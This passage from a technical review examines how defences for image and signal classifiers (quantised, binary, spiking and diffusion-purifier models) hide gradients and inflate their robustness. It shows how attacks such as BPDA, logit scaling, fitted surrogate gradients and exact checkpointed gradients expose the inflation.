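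Choosing the top 5% is a hard selection, so Zhang and colleagues tried to attack through a soft one, which uses a smooth S-shaped function to partially mask each token. The attack's loss did not meaningfully decrease in 10,000 steps. They suspect that the gradient through the soft mask conflicted with the gradient of the attack.

They also ran an attack with the real mask. At each step it found the top tokens, set them to zero, and followed the gradient through the remaining tokens. With 1,000 steps, it succeeded in 19.09% of cases at a budget of 32/256 and in 31.82% at 64/256. Attacks that ignored the defence had succeeded in 0.91% and 0.00%. A third approach, which penalised the attack for concentrating its influence in the top tokens, reached 4.55% and 26.36%.

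The attack through the hard mask works here because the 95% of tokens that the mask keeps still vary with the pixels. The attacker can treat the selection as fixed for one step, take the ordinary gradient, and select again, without needing a surrogate for the selection. This would not work for a codebook, because its output after the selection is a fixed codeword and the gradient is therefore zero. If the soft mask had been the only adaptive attack, the defence would have appeared to stop every attempt.

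### How a recent radio defence was tested

Designers of quantised defences still don't always test them with shortcut attacks. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, by Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, describes two versions of a defence for a network that identifies the type of a radio signal. One version rebuilds the signal through a codebook of 128 codewords before classifying it, and the other puts the codebook inside the classifier.

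The reported results cover two attacks, the single-step fast gradient sign method and PGD. At ε = 0.1, PGD reduced the plain classifier to about 33% accuracy, while the classifier with an internal codebook kept about 90%. The version that rebuilds the signal kept over 95% at small to medium budgets, but it was tested on signals that the attacker had computed on the plain classifier. This corresponds to the PGD test of the audio codecs, in which the attacker ignores the codec.

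Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, had relied on PGD in much the same way to test an image defence that replaces small patches with codewords. On CIFAR-10, one version kept 68.0% accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 62.0% at ε = 16/255. This slow decline is a reason to suspect masking, although they also derive a theoretical guarantee.

A stronger test of the radio defence would take little extra work. Its quantiser picks codewords at random, with probabilities that fall with squared distance in the same way as the softmax weights at τ = 1. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic already use a smooth approximation of this choice in training. An attacker could compute gradients through the same approximation, average them over many random draws with EOT, and test the altered signals on the real quantiser. They report no such attack, so the 90% and 95% figures are upper bounds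 that a better surrogate could lower considerably.

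## Networks with binary weights, low-bit arithmetic or spikes

Some networks use discrete values in every layer, usually to save memory and power. A binary network stores each weight as −1 or +1, which takes one bit where a standard network uses 32. Networks on many cheap chips can use only 8-bit whole numbers, and the neurons of a spiking network communicate through on-off pulses. Such networks often withstand gradient attacks surprisingly well, and some researchers have presented this as an added benefit of saving memory.

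### Two ways to lose the gradient

Binary weights alone do not block a gradient, because the weights are fixed after training and a network with fixed weights of ±1 has the same kind of derivative with respect to its input as any other network. Rounding the activations, which are the values each layer passes to the next, does block the gradient, just as rounding the pixels did. Engineers train these networks with the straight-through estimator, and an attacker can use it too.

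The other cause is in the loss. Trained weights are typically much smaller than 1, so weights of ±1 produce larger sums in each layer and larger logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Large logits saturate the softmax, which makes the network so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as it did in the CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested. This can happen even if no activation is rounded.

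### An early claim that came with a warning

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, proposed that very low precision can make networks more robust, in addition to saving memory and computing time. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and attacked them with the single-step fast gradient sign method. At ε = 0.3, their largest full-precision network had 17% accuracy and their largest binary network had 78%.

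Galloway and colleagues also tested binary networks that multiply their activations by a small learned factor, which returns the logits to a normal size. The largest of these kept only 16% accuracy under attack. In one of the smaller designs, the unscaled network's logits were about four times larger than those of the scaled and full-precision versions. Nearly all of the jump from 17% to 78% therefore seems to come from the size of the logits. Galloway and colleagues compared this with defensive distillation, which also inflates the logits, and warned that it creates a false notion of security.

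A transfer attack supported the same conclusion. On adversarial images computed on a small ordinary network, the full-precision models were 73% to 79% accurate and the unscaled binary models only 39% to 55%.

They also suspected a second kind of masking, caused by the jumpy gradients of binary activations. The Carlini-Wagner attack works on the logits directly, so a saturated softmax shouldn't stop it. Within 100 steps, it reduced the accuracy of almost every full-precision network to 0% but left the largest binary network at 22%. Binary networks still had about 19% accuracy after 1,000 steps. A network that drew the weights of one layer at random on every run kept 71% accuracy after 100 steps and 38% after 1,000. Each attack step faced a different random draw, so EOT would probably have lowered both figures.

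### Scaling the logits

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, largely settled the question for binary image classifiers. They ran 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, first without and then with rescaled logits. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Precision | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | PGD with scaled logits, 1 start |
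|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Full | 93.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16 | Binary weights | 91.5 | 47.3 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16 | Binary weights and activations | 89.7 | 78.0 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Full | 94.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Binary weights | 93.2 | 27.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Binary weights and activations | 87.7 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

The remedy follows from the chain rule. Let a be the logits, p = softmax(a) the probabilities, and y a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Let M(x) be the table of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

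∇ₓL = M(x)ᵀ · (p − y)

The second factor, p − y, is the error signal, and it is what vanishes when the network is too confident. Now multiply every logit by a positive number β before the softmax. The gradient becomes

∇ₓL = β · M(x)ᵀ · (p(β) − y), where p(β) = softmax(βa)

Scaling the logits doesn't change which one is highest, so it changes the loss that the attacker maximizes but not the predictions. It can't help where M(x) is zero, so an attack on a fully binary network still needs the straight-through estimator to pass a gradient through the rounded activations.

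#### Why β can be neither too large nor too small

Suppose the true class A leads class B by 120 and class C by 180.

| β | Scaled leads over B and C | Error signal for A | Error signal for B | Error signal for C | β × signal for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 and 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 12 and 18 | −0.000006 | 0.000006 | 0.00000002 | −0.0000006 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 and 1.8 | −0.32 | 0.21 | 0.11 | −0.0032 |
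| 0.001 | 0.12 and 0.18 | −0.63 | 0.33 | 0.31 | −0.0006 |

With β = 1, the probability of B is about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. Lowering β restores the error signal, but β also multiplies the whole gradient, so as β falls, the gradient peaks and then shrinks towards zero.

PGD ignores the size of the gradient, so a small β probably weakens the attack by changing the gradient's direction. At β = 0.001 the attack pushes almost as hard towards C as towards B, although C is 1.5 times as far away. Gupta and Ajanthan found that a fixed β of 0.1 weakened the attack on adversarially trained networks, whose error signals were already adequate. Accuracy under PGD rose from 48.7% to 61.3% for a full-precision network and from 41.3% to 54.2% for one with binary weights.

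They offer two ways to choose β. Network Jacobian scaling sets it to one divided by the mean singular value of M(x), which is roughly the factor by which the network magnifies a small change in the image. That mean was 35 for the binary-weight ResNet-18, giving a β of about 0.03. The method also keeps the true class's probability at least ρ = 0.01 below 1. With d classes and a lead of γ over the lowest-scoring class, this holds whenever

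β < −ln( ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ)) ) / γ

For the three classes in the example, the limit is 0.029. The other method, Hessian norm scaling, tries 100 values of β for each image and keeps the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to a small change in the image. This search adds less than a tenth of a second per image.

#### What the scaling repaired

With either choice, accuracy fell to 0.00% on all five binary-weight designs tested on CIFAR-10. Across four fully binary designs, the highest remaining accuracy was 0.45%.

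Their measurements also suggest how many images produced no gradient. The sign of the gradient is a list of 3,072 entries, and its Euclidean length is 55.4 if none of them is zero. For the binary-weight ResNet-18, the average length was 43.9. If each image's gradient was either all zeros or had no zeros, PGD had no gradient to follow on about a fifth of the images, which would account for most of the network's 27% accuracy against PGD.

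The fully binary ResNet-18 had no such zeros, yet scaling still cut its accuracy from 8.6% to 0.03%. One possible reason is that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the true class's probability to exactly 1 once its score leads the others by more than about 17. The gradient of the loss with respect to that score then becomes zero, while the tiny gradients for the other classes' scores remain, so the attack optimizes only for raising those scores and not for lowering the true class's.

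AutoAttack's difference-of-logits-ratio loss didn't fully replace the scaling. APGD with that loss reduced accuracy to 0% on the binary-weight ResNet-18, but only to 8.2% on the binary-weight VGG-16 and 6.3% on the fully binary ResNet-18. The Square attack left the fully binary ResNet-18 with 21.5% accuracy.

The problem did not arise on ImageNet. Binary networks for ImageNet usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors to the layers, and ordinary PGD broke such networks completely. The scaled networks of Galloway and colleagues had lost their apparent advantage in the same way.

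### 8-bit chips

Gupta and Ajanthan studied only binary networks, though they expected their explanation to extend to networks with more bits. Most deployed low-precision models use 8 bits. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked two such models on small commercial microcontrollers. They assumed an attacker who can feed images to the chip and see only the predicted label.

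The attacker first sends 50,000 training images to the chip and records its outputs, then uses them as labels to fine-tune a full-precision surrogate. The surrogate's output matches the chip's on 82% to 84% of CIFAR-10 images. The attacker then runs PGD on the surrogate, where nothing blocks the gradient, and transfers the resulting images to the chip. The queries took half an hour on the fastest board.

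At ε = 8/255, this procedure reduced the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. It reduced the full-precision version's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, so 8-bit arithmetic gave no visible protection.

Huckelberry and colleagues conclude instead that the transfer attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. They base this on figures from Costa and Pinto, who had run query attacks on the same designs. One of those attacks, which estimates gradients from small changes in the model's confidence, left the 8-bit model at its full 87.5% accuracy and reduced the full-precision one to 24.7%. The transfer attack did almost equal damage to both models. It looks strong on the 8-bit model and mediocre on the full-precision one only because the query attack's results differed so much. Rounding can easily spoil an estimate based on tiny differences. The two studies also allowed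 different amounts of change to the image, so their figures can't rank the attacks precisely.

The method did worse on a model that detects whether a picture contains a person. PGD reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy from 86.1% to 75.7%, and the single-step attack reduced it to 73.4%. The surrogate for this task was only about 72% accurate, so its gradients may have been a poor guide.

### Patches that survive rounding

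An attacker with a sticker can change a few pixels by any amount. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, optimised such patches on full-precision networks and tested them on versions with fewer bits. A 6 × 6 patch covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image. On VGG-16, one type of patch succeeded 87% of the time at full precision and 77% at 2 bits. Rounding can erase a change of a few colour steps, but a high-contrast patch crosses many rounding thresholds at once.

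The success rate of a second type of patch fell from 96% to 49% on the same network, so their summary, that success stays above 70% even at 2 bits, doesn't hold for every patch. On ImageNet, the success rate of the first type fell from 98% to 52% on a ResNet-34 at one of the sizes tested. Low precision makes it harder to reuse a patch from a full-precision model, but an attacker who knows the bit width can optimise the patch on a quantised copy, as Guesmi and colleagues do when they generate patches for their own defence.

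They also report that quantisation disrupts attacks that change every pixel slightly. Under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03, a network trained with quantisation kept 52.6% accuracy, compared with 3.2% for a full-precision network and 8.3% for one quantised only after training. If coarse arithmetic protected the first network, it should also have protected the one quantised after training. The experiment included neither logit scaling nor a transfer attack, at least one of which is needed before crediting a gap like this to robustness. The PGD attack may also have been weak in general, since a full-precision network with standard adversarial training kept 74.5%.

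### Spiking networks

A spiking neuron has an internal value, the membrane potential, which builds up over a series of time steps as pulses arrive. When the potential v reaches a threshold V, the neuron fires a pulse and resets:

v(t) = τ · v(t − 1) + weighted input at time t
output = 1 if v(t) ≥ V, and 0 otherwise

Here τ sets how much of the old potential carries over. The output is a step function, so the gradient is blocked in every neuron and at every time step. Engineers train such networks with surrogate gradients, which means applying BPDA to each neuron, with the slope of a smoother function in place of the step's. A common choice is a triangle of width γ on each side of the threshold:

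slope = max(0, γ − |v − V|) / γ²

If one neuron is 0.4 below its threshold and another is 2 below, a sharp surrogate gradient (γ = 0.25) gives both a slope of zero, and the attacker learns nothing from either. With γ = 1 the slopes are 0.6 and 0, so only the neuron that a small change might flip affects the attack direction. With a flat surrogate (γ = 3) they are 0.29 and 0.11, so a neuron with little chance of firing still influences the direction. The errors from surrogates that are too sharp or too flat multiply from layer to layer.

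#### Why the training surrogate makes a weak attack

Many evaluations reuse the surrogate gradient from training, though the finished model runs without one. The model's designer chose that surrogate because it led to good weights, which doesn't guarantee that it will also help an attacker find how to change an image.

Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, measured how much the choice matters. They attacked two adversarially trained spiking networks with 90% of their connections removed, using one gradient step at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They had trained one network from scratch and started the other from the weights of an ordinary robust network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

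| Slope used by the attacker | Trained from scratch | Converted from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | 89.5 |
| Identity (straight-through) | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| Triangle, γ = 0.25 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Triangle, γ = 1 (used in training) | 38.8 | 54.8 |
| Triangle, γ = 3 | 67.6 | 75.7 |
| Best single surrogate | 34.3 | 50.4 |
| Any of 19 surrogates | 27.8 | 41.1 |

The identity worked well for one rounding step in front of a classifier, but it is almost useless here because it assigns every neuron the same slope, however far the neuron is from firing. Also, the straight-through estimator is guaranteed to give the correct sign only for a single layer of such neurons, and this network has many layers.

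In the last row's ensemble, an image counts as broken if any of the 19 options succeeds. The ensemble beats the best single option by 6.5 and 9.3 points, so different surrogates break different images. Replacing the single step with APGD and cross-entropy loss reduced the converted network's accuracy to 21.1%, again with the whole ensemble.

#### A surrogate fitted to the network

The 2025 paper *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* replaces the long list of guesses with a slope derived from the network under attack. The attacker runs the model, measures the standard deviation σ of the membrane potentials, and uses

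slope = exp( −(v − V − b)² / (2σ²) ) / (σ√(2π)), with b = 0.5σ

The formula is derived from the average change in the neuron's output when its potential moves by an amount typical of its spread. This is again an average slope over a distance. The bump is wider where the potentials vary more. Most potentials lie below the threshold, so the shift b moves the bump upwards to balance the gradients on the two sides.

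On a spiking ResNet-18 without adversarial training, one gradient step at ε = 8/255 succeeded on 52.4% of CIFAR-10 images with the training surrogate and 79.6% with the fitted one. PGD succeeded on nearly all images with either surrogate (99.8% and 100%). After adversarial training, PGD's success rate depended much more on the surrogate, at 28.2% with the training surrogate and 62.2% with the fitted one. Given the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy of 90.7%, these rates correspond to robust accuracies of about 65% and 34%. Adversarial training with a weak gradient may have taught the network to resist mainly attacks that use that gradient, much as happened with thermometer encoding.

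The fitted slope does not always give the strongest attack. On a spiking VGG-11 at ε = 2/255, PGD succeeded on 39.2% of images with the fitted slope, 41.1% with the training surrogate and 48.1% with another method, HART. An evaluator would do better to add the fitted slope to an ensemble than to rely on it alone.

#### A new claim of natural robustness

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2026) reports that some spiking networks resist attack without any defence. Their best model had a clean accuracy of 73.3% on CIFAR-10 and kept 40.6% under seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The best adversarially trained model they compared it with kept 22.7%. They attribute this resistance to sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero. Max pooling sends the gradient to only one value in each small region, while average pooling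 spreads it across the region. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, accuracy under PGD fell to 33.3% and clean accuracy rose by two percentage points.

The same observations fit gradient masking. PGD does not change a pixel whose gradient is zero, so sparse gradients weaken the attack whether or not those pixels affect the network's output. Luu and Luu cite stable gradient sizes as evidence against masking, but these do not rule it out, because the trained front end of Boytsov and colleagues also had gradients of a healthy size that pointed in the wrong direction. Luu and Luu acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their benchmarks. They report no attack that uses an ensemble of surrogates, a fitted slope or queries alone, so the 40.6% is a loose upper bound.

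### Networks trained with random feedback

Some researchers train networks with local learning rules, which are easier to run on a chip and closer to how a brain might learn. Backpropagation carries the error back through the same weights the forward pass used. Feedback alignment, one of the local rules, uses fixed random matrices instead, and the forward weights adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. Other rules send the error from the output directly to each layer, or give each layer its own target.

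An attacker who runs this backward pass down to the pixels gets a direction full of random numbers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) showed this by replacing the true weights on the backward pass one layer at a time. The single-step attack weakened with each replacement, up to four layers.

Lin and Sengupta's hybrid attack copies the trained weights into a substitute with the same structure, computes the gradient there by ordinary backpropagation, with surrogate slopes for the spikes, and tests the resulting images on the original network. They describe this as a use of transferability. In the white-box case, though, the substitute computes the same outputs as the target because it has the same weights and neurons. The attacker discards only the training rule, which is not part of the finished model.

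The hybrid was the strongest of their single-step attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and recordings of hand gestures. They call the apparent robustness "largely an artifact of gradient obfuscation". The hybrid also worked on locally trained networks without spikes. Their multi-step test was less thorough because PGD took only three steps, each of size 0.07, which is larger than the total perturbation they allowed on CIFAR-10.

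### How much protection low precision really gives

Without adversarial training, attacks reduce the accuracy of both binary and full-precision classifiers to about 0% on CIFAR-10, so any real difference in robustness can only appear between adversarially trained networks. Gupta and Ajanthan adversarially trained one full-precision ResNet-18 and three with binary weights, all in the same way. Under the strongest attack they tried on each, the full-precision network kept 47.2% accuracy and the binary ones kept between 39.3% and 42.1%, so binary weights seem to reduce robustness somewhat.

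A larger network may recover the accuracy that binary weights lose under attack. Galloway and colleagues applied PGD training to digit classifiers of several sizes and attacked them with a single step at ε = 0.3. The smallest binary network kept 67% accuracy, against 80% for its full-precision counterpart, while the largest binary and full-precision networks both kept about 85%. A single-step attack is weak evidence that the largest networks are equally robust, but a network with one-bit weights could plausibly need more weights to learn a robust boundary.

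How spiking networks compare with ordinary ones depends on the attack and the budget. Schmolli and colleagues compared a spiking network with the ordinary network it was converted from. After 5,000 queries of Square at ε = 8/255, the spiking network kept 36.3% accuracy and the ordinary one 32.7%, which they interpreted as greater resilience. APGD with cross-entropy loss was stronger, reducing accuracy to 21.1% and 19.3% and narrowing the gap. The spiking network had also received 80 more epochs of adversarial training, which could explain a lead that small.

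At ε = 2/255, the same attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 79.5% and the spiking network's to 62.6%. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs in 200 classes, PGD at that budget reduced accuracy to 39.6% for the ordinary network with all its connections and 25.8% for its spiking counterpart. The attack on a spiking network relies on approximate gradients, so the spiking networks' true accuracy under attack may be even lower.

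## When the exact gradient is stronger than the shortcut

Athalye and colleagues designed BPDA to expose false robustness by bypassing components whose gradients are missing or misleading. Some defences have a usable gradient, though, and an evaluator who bypasses it anyway can get a weaker attack and an inflated robustness score.

### Sabre and one line of code

Sabre, which appeared at a leading security conference in 2024, is a defence of the form f(g(x)), where g filters and rebuilds the input and f is an adversarially trained classifier. It is similar to ME-Net, which attackers had broken in 2020. Sabre's designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defence.

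The designers described g as fully differentiable, but their evaluation code wrapped it in BPDA with the identity as the substitute. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, removed the wrapper by changing only one line of the code. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, accuracy fell below 5%. Increasing the attack from 7 to 100 steps reduced it to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the same fix reduced accuracy to 0% at the original budget. The designers replied that they had used BPDA only to ensure differentiability, regardless of the implementation details.

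They then added a rounding step, with code that was supposed to give it a slope. The code works out to roughly

output = round(x) − e·x, for a small positive e

so the slope is −e almost everywhere. This reverses the sign of the gradient, so PGD moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini wrapped the rounding step in identity BPDA and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, using a model trained with the designers' code. A third version rounded to eight levels with no slope at all and seemed to keep 90% accuracy. Skipping the rounding during the attack and restoring it for scoring reduced that to 0%.

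The identity was therefore the mistake in the first version of Sabre and the remedy in the next two.

### What the attacker loses with the identity

On the backward pass, the shortcut replaces J(x), the defence's table of derivatives, with the identity. The attacker still knows which changes to the cleaned image would push the classifier towards an error, but not which changes to the original pixels would produce them. Replacing J(x) loses no useful information when the defence is rounding, because J(x) is then all zeros, but when the defence is a filter, J(x) can be the most useful part of the calculation.

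Suppose g replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, so that z₁ = z₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the loss is 2z₁ − z₂. The classifier's gradient is (2, −1). An attacker who uses the identity raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount. The average stays the same, and so does the loss, however many steps the attack takes. The exact gradient is

J(x)ᵀ · (2, −1) = (0.5, 0.5)

which raises both pixels. If each goes up by 0.03, so does the loss. The identity failed in the same way on the two codewords, but here the attacker could have had the right answer from ordinary backpropagation.

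The identity is generally a poor approximation for the gradient of a defence that removes adversarial changes. The condition g(x) ≈ x means that the output resembles the input as a whole, but the attack depends on how g responds to a change of a few colour steps. If a purifier works as intended, its output is nearly the same with or without that change, so its average slope in that direction is close to 0. The attacker has to find the directions in which the purifier fails, and the identity can't distinguish them because its slope is 1 in every direction.

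### Diffusion purifiers and their memory problem

Diffusion purifiers rely on added noise to drown out the attacker's change. The best-known one, DiffPure, comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). On CIFAR-10 it works roughly like this:

1. Mix the image with random noise, x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise. With the standard noise schedule, the two weights are about 0.95 and 0.32.
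2. Run a network that estimates the noise in x′, and remove a little of it.
3. Repeat the second step about 100 times, then classify the result.

Software can differentiate all of this, but backpropagation normally stores the internal values of every layer, and 100 runs of a large network produce more of them than a processor can hold. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* explains that earlier purification papers had the same problem, so they used approximate gradients or tested only black-box attacks. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that most designers considered BPDA the strongest adaptive white-box attack, since it didn't need the purifier's gradient.

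The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it is only as accurate as the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead differentiated directly through the defence when memory allowed, and otherwise through a shortened copy that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. They compared these attacks with identity BPDA on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

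| Defence | Identity BPDA | Gradient through the defence or a shortened copy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| ADP, an older relative | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO, not a diffusion model | 47.18 | 0.00 |

The shortened copy is itself a shortcut, like the single round of JPEG that broke a defence of 50 rounds. These results are therefore evidence against using the identity in place of a purifier, but not against shortcuts in general.

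Whether another defence, SODEF, seemed to help depended on how the attack computed the gradient. Without SODEF, the classifier kept 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With SODEF, it kept 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method, but only 49.28% with direct backpropagation.

### Recomputing what does not fit in memory

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of a long purifier by trading memory for time:

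1. Run the purifier forwards and save only the image after each denoising step, discarding the network's internal values.
2. Go to the last step, fetch the image that went into it, and run that one step again with the same random noise, this time keeping the internal values.
3. Carry the gradient back through the step, discard the internal values, and do the same for the step before.

A hundred saved CIFAR-10 images take up about 1.2 megabytes. The attacker needs the internal values of only one step at a time, and the only extra computation is a second forward pass.

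*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks on DiffPure using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell from about 90% on clean images to 81.40% under identity BPDA, 71.29% under the adjoint method, 51.13% under an attack using a shortened copy, and 45.83% under PGD with the exact gradient. The exact-gradient attack used 200 steps and averaged over 20 random draws at each. Doubling either number made no real difference, which suggests that this attack had nearly reached its limit.

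The exact gradient is still slow to compute, which makes the identity tempting. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports about 17 seconds per attack step on one high-end processor, with ten draws in parallel. At that rate, a hundred steps on one image would take 28 minutes, and 256 images would take five days if no attack succeeded early.

### Exact gradients that were wrong

An attack can use the full gradient in name and still get it wrong. Kassis and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, went through earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers and identified several problems:

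- **Mismatched times.** A common software library rounds the time at which each denoising step runs. If the checkpointing code does not round it in the same way, the repeated steps differ slightly from the original ones. On one test image, at DiffPure's usual setting, the accumulated error was as large as the gradient itself.
- **Missing routes.** GDMP compares the image with the original input at every step and uses the result to guide the denoising. The input therefore affects the output by a second route, which earlier attacks had ignored.
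- **Mixed step sizes.** One attack, DiffHammer, ran the purifier forwards in small steps and then computed the gradient as if the steps had been larger.
- **Too few random draws.** Earlier attacks typically averaged over 10 to 20 draws. The gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64.

They also warn that if a guided purifier uses random numbers in its guidance, the repeated steps have to use the same numbers.

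The next table compares their corrected gradient with earlier results from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which also used full gradients. It gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Defence | How the final image was scored | Earlier gradient | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | One purification | 62.11 | 48.05 |
| DiffPure | Any error in 20 purifications counts | 56.25 | 30.86 |
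| GDMP | Any error in 20 purifications counts | 40.97 | 10.55 |

The last two rows are better evidence about the gradient than the first, because Kassis and colleagues repeated the earlier set-up for them. In the first row they averaged over 128 draws, which may explain some of the improvement.

The corrected gradient has less of an advantage over a good shortcut. In the single-purification test on DiffPure, a shortened copy had already reached 48.28%, practically the same as the corrected gradient's 48.05%. In another test, on 256 images, the exact gradient was 4.3 points stronger. Kassis and colleagues regard this as settling the matter, but the difference is only 11 images.

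Leaving the guidance out of the gradient had its largest effect on MimicDiffusion. This purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance has no gradient to follow. Its reported accuracy under attack was 92.67%. When the attack included the guidance, 2.73% of images were classified correctly after all 128 purifications, and 25.78% were classified correctly by majority vote over the 128.

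### One purification or a majority vote

With a random purifier, a model can classify the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose the chance of an error is 10% on each run. The image will usually pass a single test. Ten tests will produce at least one error 65% of the time, but six or more errors only about once in 7,000 sets of ten. Whether the image counts as robust therefore depends on how many tests are run and whether failure means one error or a majority.

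Kassis and colleagues scored the purifiers by two rules. In the worst-case test, the attack succeeds if any of ten purifications leads to an error at any step of the attack. This represents an attacker who can keep resubmitting an image, as a spammer might. In the majority-vote test, the defender purifies the image ten times and outputs the most common class, so the attacker has to change that class. Kassis and colleagues propose the vote as a better way both to use these purifiers and to score them.

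The table gives the percentage of 256 CIFAR-10 images that survived each test at ε = 8/255.

| Defence | Gradient | Worst case of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Identity BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffPure | Full, with errors | 36.91 | not reported |
| DiffPure | Full, corrected | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| GDMP | Identity BPDA | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| GDMP | Full, with errors | 31.05 | not reported |
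| GDMP | Full, corrected | 7.03 | 16.80 |

The faulty full gradient was weaker than the identity. An evaluator who had compared only those two would have concluded that BPDA was the stronger attack and reported a figure almost twice the corrected one for DiffPure, or four times for GDMP. (The faulty rows come from the DiffHammer paper and used plain PGD, while the others used AutoAttack, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference.)

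The worst-case figures also include errors the attack didn't cause. DiffPure misclassifies about 11% of unaltered images after a single purification, and it has up to 1,000 chances to make a mistake during a 100-step attack. Kassis and colleagues give no figure for unaltered images with the same number of tries. The majority vote largely avoids this problem, and the exact gradient still cuts DiffPure's accuracy under that vote from 72.27% to 39.45%.

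Voting seems to protect against small changes. With 128 purifications per image, DiffPure kept 47.72% accuracy and GDMP 32.81%, even though the attack also averaged over more draws. A different attack reduced both to about 3% or less by making smooth changes across many pixels. It limited them by a measure of visual similarity instead of ε, so its results are weak evidence about robustness at 8/255.

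### Recent purifiers scored with the identity

Defence designers still report identity BPDA as an adaptive attack. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets the amount of noise separately for each image. It tests this method on three purifiers against identity BPDA and against PGD through a shortened copy of the purifier, both with EOT. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255.

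| Purifier with adjusted noise | Identity BPDA | PGD through a shortened copy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 82.10 | 48.63 |
| GDMP | 80.99 | 40.95 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 87.30 | 56.45 |

Sun and colleagues say that BPDA ignores the purifier's effect on the gradient, and treat PGD as their main test. Only the right-hand column is a reasonable estimate of robustness. For DiffPure, the adjustment raised that figure by only 0.65 points, about the size of the variation between runs. It improved clean accuracy more clearly, by 3.58 points.

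*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) uses identity BPDA for its only white-box test. Its purifier is deterministic once the seed is fixed, and moves the image in 232 small steps towards one that is more typical under a generative model. Accuracy was 69.08% under 20 steps of identity BPDA, and 67.9% under 200 steps on a smaller sample. The paper justifies using the identity on the grounds that the purifier's projections and repeated optimisation make it hard to differentiate. But a projection has a usable gradient almost everywhere, and checkpointing is designed for differentiating through long chains of steps. The exact gradient would take a lot of computation, since each step already contains a gradient, and it might be misleading, but only testing it would show whether it is.

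Their comparison with other purifiers is also uneven. They list DiffPure at 42.2% under a heading that describes the attack as BPDA with EOT, but Li and colleagues obtained that figure with the full gradient. Under identity BPDA, Li and colleagues measured 81.40% for DiffPure in its original configuration, well above the new purifier's score. The difference in attacks could therefore account for the new purifier's entire apparent lead of more than 25 points.

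### Counting an image as robust only if every attack fails

The exact gradient gave the stronger attack on the first Sabre, the diffusion purifiers, and some of the compressors that Räber and colleagues tested, while the identity shortcut was stronger against the trained front end of Boytsov and colleagues and the later versions of Sabre. An evaluator rarely knows beforehand which kind of component a new defence contains, so it makes sense to run both attacks and score each on the intact model. As in AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails.

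Taking the lower of the two accuracy figures isn't enough, because the attacks may break different images. Suppose a defended model classifies ten images correctly before any attack, and two attacks give these results:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | 60% |
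| Identity BPDA | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 60% |
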